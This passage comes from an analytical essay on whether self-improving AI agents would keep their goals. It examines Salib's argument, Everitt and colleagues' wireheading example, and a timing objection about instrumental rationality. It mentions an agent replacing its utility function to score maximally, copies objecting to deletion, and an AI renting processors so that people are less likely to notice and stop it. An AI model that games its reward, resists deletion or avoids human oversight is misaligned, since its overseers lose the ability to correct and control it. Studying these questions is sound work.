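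The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is more relevant. It implies that either today's models don't object to stronger successors or their objections make little difference. It doesn't refute the prediction of a plateau, because that prediction applies only if AIs get what they want.

### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

Salib assumes that an agent has reason to avoid losing its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess for rewards. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the highest score.

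Whether the agent types the command depends on how it judges the future. If it judges by the utility function it will have then, the command looks perfect. If it judges by its present function and foresees that it would stop trying to win, it leaves the command alone. If it ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it may change its goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that the freedom to self-modify is harmless only for the second type of agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves its goal alone, and Everitt and colleagues show that essentially all of them do.

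These results are about idealised agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists as an open question whether goals persist when systems based on language models keep revising how they improve themselves.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its goals, but not to keep those goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, so she leaves the wall half finished. They argue that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

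The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that she won't get one. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but denies that giving one up is irrational.

The dispute is about L in the risk formula. If Marian judges the outcome by the state of the wall, losing the goal is a disaster and L is close to zero. If she thinks a failure doesn't count once she has stopped caring, losing the goal is no worse than staying as she is, so L equals V. The highest acceptable risk is then G/G, or 100%, and she should accept any change that has some chance of helping.

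The theory of metareasoning supports the first answer, because its utilities depend on the state of the world, and a half-painted wall stays half painted after Marian loses interest. Gallow likewise finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires, even when they are random. Southan and colleagues show at most that an agent could have a goal without judging its whole future by it.

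If they are right, an AI could see Salib's danger and go ahead without being irrational, so we couldn't predict that it would be cautious just because it was rational. But their objection applies only to an agent that itself becomes the changed thinker. Suppose the wire-bender builds a separate successor, which then takes all the wire for casting. The wire-bender still exists and still wants to bend wire, so it fails at its own goal. The objection also weakens the case for self-improvement that Salib attacks, because an agent that may drop its goal tomorrow can expect fewer later decisions in which being smarter would serve that goal.

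An agent might even change some of its goals on purpose. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues, contrary to Salib, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, and that they will fix whatever they themselves regard as flaws. An AI with something like curiosity might replace it with a calculation of what information is worth. It would lose one of its goals but might be better off by the standards of the rest.

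### More thinking or a different thinker

Salib's argument is about changing the system that thinks, but an agent can often think more without changing that system. A computation changes the agent's estimates but not its utilities, so an agent that runs the same program for longer isn't giving its resources to a mind with a different goal, though it may still reason badly.

| What the agent does | What it changes | How it could lose its goal |
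|---|---|---|
| Runs the same program for longer | Its estimates | Little risk if its goal is separate from its estimates |
| Moves to a faster machine | Its speed | A very great speed-up might change what it finds worth doing |
| Makes copies of itself | The number of thinkers | Copies with goals about themselves become rivals |
| Retrains itself | Its reasoning, and perhaps its goals | It learns to value something else |
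| Builds a new system | Everything | The new system has other goals and takes its resources |

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but has two reservations. First, an AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. This applies less to an AI that can rent processors. Second, a large enough change in speed might change the goal. A simulated human brain running very fast would find the outside world very slow, and might soon want different things from the person it came from. This seems unlikely to happen to an agent that only doubles its speed.

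The danger from copies is harder to judge. An agent could limit it by deleting each copy when it finishes its task, but a copy with a goal about itself might object to being deleted. Salib adds that large groups such as companies and governments often behave in ways that none of their members want.

The distinction between thinking more and changing the agent is clearest in a design like Schmidhuber's, where the utility function is a separate part of the program. In a trained neural network, the same parameters may encode both the goals and the reasoning ability, so training that improves reasoning may also change the goals.

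An agent should compare a risky change with any safer ways of thinking better that are available, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose its expected result is 0.85. Retraining would raise this to 0.90 but carry a 3% risk of losing everything, for an average of 0.873, which is still better than doing nothing. But if renting a faster machine would raise the result to 0.89 after rent, with no risk to the goal, the agent should rent the machine. It should choose retraining only if the risk is below 1.1%.
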